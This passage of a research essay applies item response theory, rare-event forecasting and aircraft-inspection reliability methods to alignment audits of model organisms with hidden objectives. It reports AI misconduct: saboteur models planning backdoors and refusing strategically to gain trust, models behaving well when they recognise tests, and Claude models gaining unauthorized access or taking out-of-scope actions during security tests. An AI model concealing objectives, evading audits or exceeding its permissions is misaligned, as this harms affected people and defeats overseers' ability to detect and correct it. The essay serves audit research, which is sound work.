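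One rubric, volume, covers questions that are hard only because they combine many easy ones, such as ten additions that must all be right. An audit can be hard in the same way. Lamerton and Roger counted a confession only if it named the politician, the kind of user and the resulting behavior. Requiring all three can make a model look harder to audit even when its objective is no better hidden.

### Testing whether one scale is enough

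Item response models with a single ability make three main assumptions, which Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, set out for the two-parameter model:

- **Monotonicity:** more ability always means a higher chance of success.
- **Unidimensionality:** one ability accounts for the results.
- **Local independence:** once ability and difficulty are known, one result says nothing more about another.

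Repeated runs violate the last assumption, because a tool that suits a model suits it in all 16 runs. Adding a term for each pairing of a method with a model corrects for this. If that term has a standard deviation of one logit, the standard error of a typical AuditBench model's difficulty is about 0.3 logits, twice what 208 independent runs would give.

The Rasch model's other two assumptions imply that the gap between two methods, in logits, is the same on every organism. On AuditBench's document-trained models with supervised concealment, scaffolded text completion succeeds 86.6% of the time and chat alone 40.2%, a gap of 2.3 logits. On transcript-trained KTO models, no tool beats chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, which is less than 0.3 logits if chat succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. The Rasch model therefore fits these results badly.

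A low discrimination *a* on the transcript-trained KTO models could account for this, since it would shrink every gap between methods. But as long as *a* is positive, the better method stays better on every organism, regardless of difficulty.

In AuditBench, the ranking of two auditing methods reverses between behaviors. With Petri's summaries, the agent detected deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It detected concern about animals in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat. Petri is 1.6 logits better than chat on the first behavior and 2.4 logits worse on the second. If the runs are independent, each difference is about four times its standard error. The evidence is weaker than that because each behavior has only four models, but chance is still unlikely to explain both differences. The internal tools suggest a smaller, less certain reversal, since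 they help under supervised concealment and hurt under KTO.

On a single scale, Petri would have a somewhat lower ability score than chat because its overall detection rate is lower. An auditor who relied on this score would never choose Petri, even to look for deference.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a statistic that could flag such methods automatically. It measures how probable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones gets a low score even if its total looks normal. The statistic detected at least 80% of models instructed to change their behavior on only some test questions, at a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models. A low score would likewise identify an auditing method that needs its own scale.

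Whether one scale fits also determines how well difficulty estimates hold up when the set of auditing tools changes. Jeckeln and colleagues say that one advantage of item response theory is that a question's difficulty does not depend on who took the test, but Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that the estimates may change with the set of test-takers. Difficulty is independent of the test-takers only to the extent that the model fits. Suppose researchers add the improved honesty steering from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* to the AuditBench results. If one scale fits, the new tool gets a high ability and the organisms' difficulties stay about the same. If the tool works mainly on document-trained organisms, adding it will make those organisms look easier relative to the rest.

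### Several abilities

A multidimensional model gives each method more than one ability. With two, the probability of success is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *b*)))

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ say how much each ability helps on a particular organism. One might be skill at asking varied questions and the other skill at holding long conversations. If chat is stronger on the first and Petri on the second, chat can win on concern for animals and Petri on deference. But two abilities can reproduce four detection rates whatever they are, so this explanation needs testing on other behaviors.

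Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability could not summarize their safety benchmarks. It fitted poorly and accounted for 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and a single safety score would hide this trade-off. Even with 134 models in this part of the analysis, the researchers could not determine whether there are two abilities or three. The number would be much harder to determine with only 13 sets of tools.

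A simpler option is to fit a separate scale for each family of methods, so that every organism has a behavioral, an internal and a data-based difficulty. An objective with a rare trigger and training documents that state it openly might be at 3 on the behavioral scale and −1 on the data-based one. The organism's properties could also count differently on each scale. A rare trigger should make an objective much harder to detect from behavior, but little or no harder to detect by comparing model weights.

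Separate scales for behavioral and internal methods would not fix everything, because Petri and chat are both behavioral and still swap ranks. Results from internal methods are just as mixed. On document-trained models, the original honesty steering did worse than chat alone, while the improved version found the behavior in most runs. Grouping methods whose results rise and fall together may work better than grouping them by what they examine.

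The formula with two abilities also lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other, which isn't always realistic. Zhou and colleagues illustrate a different rule, in which an AI system fails a task if even one of the task's demands exceeds the matching ability. An audit often works this way, since the agent has to bring out the evidence and also recognize it. A model of that process multiplies two probabilities:

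*P* = *P*(evidence appears) × *P*(agent recognizes it)

If the agent recognizes the evidence only 20% of the time, a tool that raises the probability of the evidence appearing in its output from 50% to 90% raises the detection rate only from 10% to 18%. The tool would look weak on a single scale, although a better agent could use it well. AuditBench separately tests tool outputs by having a judge who knows the answer look for evidence, and these tests could help estimate how often the evidence appears.

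To choose between these statistical models, researchers could hide all 16 runs for some combinations of method and organism, fit each model to the remaining results, and compare how well the models predict the hidden ones. If a model with several abilities predicts no better than a model with one, a single difficulty for each organism is enough. If it predicts better, a developer that audits with only some of the methods needs each organism's difficulty for those methods, because an average over all methods could make a hard organism look easy.

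## Extending results beyond the hardest model that was built

Difficulty estimates describe model organisms that researchers have already built. A developer's safety argument is about a different model, whose hidden objective, if it has one, may be harder to find than any that researchers have implanted. In that case, nobody has measured the detection rate the developer needs.

Existing results help most when the objective is harder to find because of something builders have already varied, such as how often its trigger appears. If researchers have audited organisms with triggers in one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000, they can extend the trend to one in 10,000 and estimate the uncertainty. But the objective may be hard to find for a reason that no organism shares. The model might recognize an audit and behave well until it ends, or it might have developed its objective in ordinary training.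 Researchers can't extend a trend to these cases because they have no relevant measurements.

### Testing a forecast on Pando

Builders can test a forecasting method by setting aside the results for their hardest organisms, predicting them from the results for the easier ones, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Pando, the suite of models with hidden decision trees, suits this test because its difficulty rises with tree depth. Auditors who saw only ten examples predicted 94.4% of decisions correctly at depth 1, 83.9% at depth 2 and 64.5% at depth 3. The test would be to forecast their accuracy at depth 4 from these figures.

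A straight line through these figures gives 51.0% at depth 4 but 36% at depth 5, which is worse than guessing. A logistic curve avoids this by leveling off at a floor *c*, the accuracy of an auditor who has learned nothing. To fit one, convert each accuracy *A* to its position between the floor and 100%, then to log-odds:

*g* = (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

*y* = ln(*g*/(1 − *g*))

A straight line through the three values of *y* then gives the forecast.

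| | Floor of 50% | Floor of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| *y* at depth 1 | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| *y* at depth 2 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| *y* at depth 3 | −0.90 | −1.32 |
| Value of the line at depth 4 | −2.33 | −2.86 |
| Forecast accuracy at depth 4 | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| Measured accuracy at depth 4 | 57.2% | 57.2% |

The higher floor gives a much better forecast, but it would have been hard to justify in advance. A coin toss is right 50% of the time. Zhong and colleagues let each tree answer "yes" to between 40% and 60% of inputs, so an auditor who always gave a tree's more common answer would be right about 55% of the time if the trees are spread evenly over that range. But with only ten examples, the auditor would often misjudge which answer is more common and average about 52%. A simple program that copied the answer of the most similar example got 59.0% at depth 4 without inferring any rule.

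Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The three accuracies have 90% margins of error between 2.8 and 4.9 points, which give a forecast range of about 53% to 57% with the lower floor and 56% to 60% with the higher one. The measured accuracy is at the edge of one range and inside the other, so it is weak evidence about which floor is right.

Detection rates have a floor because auditors sometimes name the objective by luck. A forecast detection rate will level off at that floor however well hidden the objective is, and those lucky guesses shouldn't count as protection.

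A family of models meant for forecasting needs several difficulty levels at which auditors succeed some of the time. If auditors find nothing at any level, there is no trend to extend. This happened with Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models when the auditor did not know which politician the models were loyal to.

### The largest crack an inspection can miss

Engineers who inspect aircraft parts for cracks also have to reason about what they did not find. *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a US Department of Defense handbook on measuring how reliable such inspections are, gives the aim as determining the largest crack an inspection can miss, rather than the smallest it can find.

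Inspectors examine specimens with cracks of known size, and an analyst fits a curve for the probability of detection, POD, at each size *a*. One common form is

ln(POD/(1 − POD)) = β₀ + β₁ ln *a*

The size at which the curve reaches 90% is called a90. An estimate of a90 is too small about half the time, so engineers use a larger value, a90/95, calculated to exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments.

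For audits, "size" could be any property whose increase makes an objective easier to find, such as the expression rate. The equivalent of a90/95 would be the expression rate above which auditors find at least 90% of objectives, with 95% confidence.

Much of the handbook's advice also applies to audits. For hit-or-miss results, it calls for at least 60 flawed sites, preferably 120, and at least three times as many sound ones. AuditBench has 56 organisms and no clean models. Cracks that inspectors always find or always miss add little information about the curve. The inspectors tested should be a random sample of those who will do the real work, because testing only the best one makes the inspection look too reliable. In one of the handbook's examples, pooling data from four different disks gives an average curve that fits none of them. Pooling AuditBench's four training combinations could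 also produce a curve that fits none of them.

A simpler test uses flaws of a single size. NASA's standard version requires 29 flawed specimens. If the true detection rate were 90%, inspectors would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so finding them all shows with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%. In the saboteur game, the auditor caught all three saboteurs, which by the same reasoning rules out only detection rates below about 37%.

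Engineers assume that a part contains a crack just small enough for inspection to miss, and calculate whether it could grow to a dangerous size. They therefore don't need to forecast how often they would find smaller cracks. A developer could likewise assume that its model has an objective just too subtle for the audit to detect, and ask whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent serious harm.

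Unlike a smaller crack, which is harder to find but also less dangerous, an objective with a rarer trigger could be just as damaging on a single occasion. It does harm less often, but that harm could still be serious, so the developer can't assume that whatever the audit missed is minor.

A clean audit with a 90% detection rate lowers the odds of a hidden objective by at most a factor of ten. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* describes the same limit in aircraft inspection. Commercial aircraft must have a probability of catastrophic failure of about one in a billion per flight hour, and one inspection with 90% detection contributes only a factor of ten toward that.

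Reliability figures can also stay in use after the evidence for them is no longer available. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traced the flaw sizes that NASA assumes its certified inspectors can find without individual testing. Some came from a 1973 analysis that contained mathematical errors and made inspections look more sensitive than a modern analysis does. Others were based on undocumented judgment. NASA has used these sizes successfully in many programs, but for decades nobody could check where they came from. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing the result of every run.

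### Forecasting behavior too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show how to get information from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Two prompts may both produce harmless answers even though one has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This chance, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, can often be calculated from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear.

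The highest values of *p* matter most, and they rise as the number of prompts grows. To forecast them, the researchers convert each *p* to a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that in the upper tail the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* is close to a straight line, *αψ* + *β*, where *α* is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score of the worst prompt expected among *n*:

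*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *β*)/*α*

Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has *p* = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the worst prompt is about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) in 100,000.

The researchers tested this on prompts that try to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous substances. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, and were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

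The two methods differed more when forecasting how often a prompt would exceed a chosen risk level that no test prompt had reached. With 1,000 test prompts, the tail method's forecasts were off by an average factor of about six, and the bell curve's by about 10,000. As with Pando's floor, the forecast depended largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Jones and colleagues also tested the methods on misaligned choices. They gave a Claude model up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The tail method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the tail method's error rose to 14 points.

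Builders could use the method even where auditors have scored zero. For the secretly loyal models, they could measure the probability of a confession that names the politician, instead of waiting for a model to produce one. If that probability fell steadily as the concealment got stronger, they would have a trend to extend even though no auditor had seen a confession. An auditor of a real model could not do this directly, because measuring the probability requires knowing what the confession would say.

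The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. The researchers did not study what happens when they differ, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A password trigger could defeat the method, since the model might respond normally to every prompt without the password and give no sign of what it does when the password appears. The forecast also applies only to more prompts to the same model, so an auditor can use it to judge whether a longer audit would have found the behavior, but not whether the audit would work on a model that hides it better.

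### Whether real cases would be easier or harder

Even a well-measured curve applies only to flaws like those in the specimens. The Department of Defense handbook warns that unrepresentative cracks can make a test "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". Parker and colleagues distinguish flaws that arise naturally from those that engineers produce by stressing a part or cutting into it. They define a transfer function, which relates an inspection's signals for one type of flaw to its signals for another. An equivalent for audits would require models confirmed to have developed hidden objectives on their own.

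Some evidence suggests that model organisms are easier to audit than real cases would be. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations, and training on invented documents can teach a model to describe its own objective. Treutlein and colleagues got incriminating statements from their saboteurs by writing the start of an answer and by reading the models' private notes, but they suspect these methods may work only on models trained in these ways. One saboteur completed the phrase "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. It had not been trained on invented documents about sabotage, and the researchers think it may have picked up the intention through subliminal learning from the model that generated its training examples. The outcome of the game probably did not depend on such statements, because the auditor also found open sabotage by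 all three models.

Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits are at least as hard as those in Pando. If most internal tools fail on small models with simple rules, they are unlikely to do better on large models with complicated objectives. This argument is reasonable for the tools themselves, but real auditors can also choose their own inputs, which could make their audits easier.

There is also evidence that organisms are harder to detect than real cases would be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the difficulty of producing models with coherent or subtle misaligned goals. A model that became misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks misbehaved inconsistently across settings. Models trained to lie about certain information admitted it when pressed. The model in the 2025 auditing game needed intensive further training before it stopped confessing. If ordinary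 training goes wrong in similarly clumsy ways, a real case would be easier to catch than an organism with concealment training.

However, Anthropic ran most of these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku through Claude Sonnet 4, and acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6 is more capable and coherent. The evidence also comes only from misalignment that researchers noticed, so it would not include a well-hidden objective that a training run had produced.

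Models sometimes misbehave in ways that nobody implanted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth only after noticing that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

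In nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If runs are independent, a tester who ran the same exercise five times would have a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

None of these cases establishes a hidden objective, so they can't provide a detection rate for one. But they reveal a source of error that auditing games tend to leave out. Anthropic missed the fourth case because it did not search the transcripts where the behavior was visible.

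### When the model recognizes the audit

An audit that catches every existing model organism could still miss a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Treutlein and colleagues list this as a limitation of their game, which did not test whether the saboteurs could recognize an audit and hide.

One of their transcripts shows what such behavior might look like. A fictional employee pressed a saboteur to release an AI model without authorization. The saboteur refused after reasoning that, if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom to sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behavior.

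How much a model's ability to recognize tests reduces detection depends on its strategy. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of an audit's 2,000 transcripts if it believed they were all real use. If it recognizes a random 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in 0.1%, and there is still an 86% chance that at least one transcript shows the misbehavior. But if the model misbehaves only when it is certain the situation is real, and no test can make it certain, the chance is zero and more transcripts won't help.

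Anthropic's February report found that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being tested roughly as often as its predecessor did, and that this had a moderate effect on its behavior, mainly on whether it cooperated with misuse. Anthropic judged that this reasoning was not hiding important problems, partly because the company had also examined the model's internals and its behavior in real pilot use.

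XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in tests based on the incident. They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because improved training made them safer or because they recognized the tests, which would make the tests less informative.

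Builders could turn this into a measurable dimension. The organisms that Kane and colleagues trained already misbehave only when told in their instructions that nobody reviews their answers. A graded family could replace that explicit statement with fainter signs of a test, such as implausible names or empty files, and train each organism to behave well when it detects them. Auditors could then measure how realistic a scenario has to be before the objective appears. This would still leave out signs that builders have not thought of.

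### How risk reports use audit results

Anthropic has used alignment audits as evidence in a series of risk reports. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic (2025) said that its safety policy did not yet depend on the report's argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and listed audit results and tests on model organisms among the evidence. A forum post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, objected that the audit's scenarios were so unrealistic that Claude could easily have faked good behavior.

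In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claims that its usual training is unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals, that the audit found no sign of any, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an audit of this kind. Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone, but concludes from all three that the chance of such goals is very low.

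In the report, Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It expects narrow behaviors, such as backdoors from poisoned data, to be especially hard to catch, so it assumes that some rare forms may have escaped the audit and relies on monitoring and other safeguards to contain them.

Later reports give more attention to what a model could hide. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) from April includes secret keeping among the relevant capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which covers Mythos 5 and a second model, argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. It supports this with four narrower claims:

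| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way these models were trained | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment audit | Unlikely |

Four moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. The record of earlier models partly depends on earlier audits, so a type of objective that audits consistently miss would weaken both that record and the audit evidence.

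The August report also lists limitations, mostly about extrapolation. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and misalignment that depends on context might be harder to find than expected. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from very low to low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post on the report, notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident when it published the report.

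This argument has received limited outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their METR review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude from the saboteur game that Anthropic's audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company, provided a human reads the transcripts. This claim is narrower than these reports need, because it does not cover models that conceal their sabotage, do slightly worse work on purpose or recognize that they are being audited.

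A safety argument can include this gap in the calculation. As before, let *o* be the odds that the model has a hidden objective, and assume that the audit raises no false alarms. Let *w* be the probability that such an objective, if it exists, is of a kind that organisms have tested. The audit detects those objectives with probability *s*₁ and any others with probability *s*₂. Then

odds after a clean audit = *o* × [*w*(1 − *s*₁) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*₂)]

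Take *o* = 0.25, the 20% chance used earlier, with *w* = 0.8 and *s*₁ = 0.9.

| Detection of tested kinds, *s*₁ | Detection of other kinds, *s*₂ | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 6.5% |
| 99% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.3% |

If model organisms covered every kind of objective, the chance in the first row would be 2.4%. Once auditors find 90% of the objectives that builders know how to implant, finding half of the objectives they don't know how to implant lowers the risk more than finding nearly all of the ones they do.
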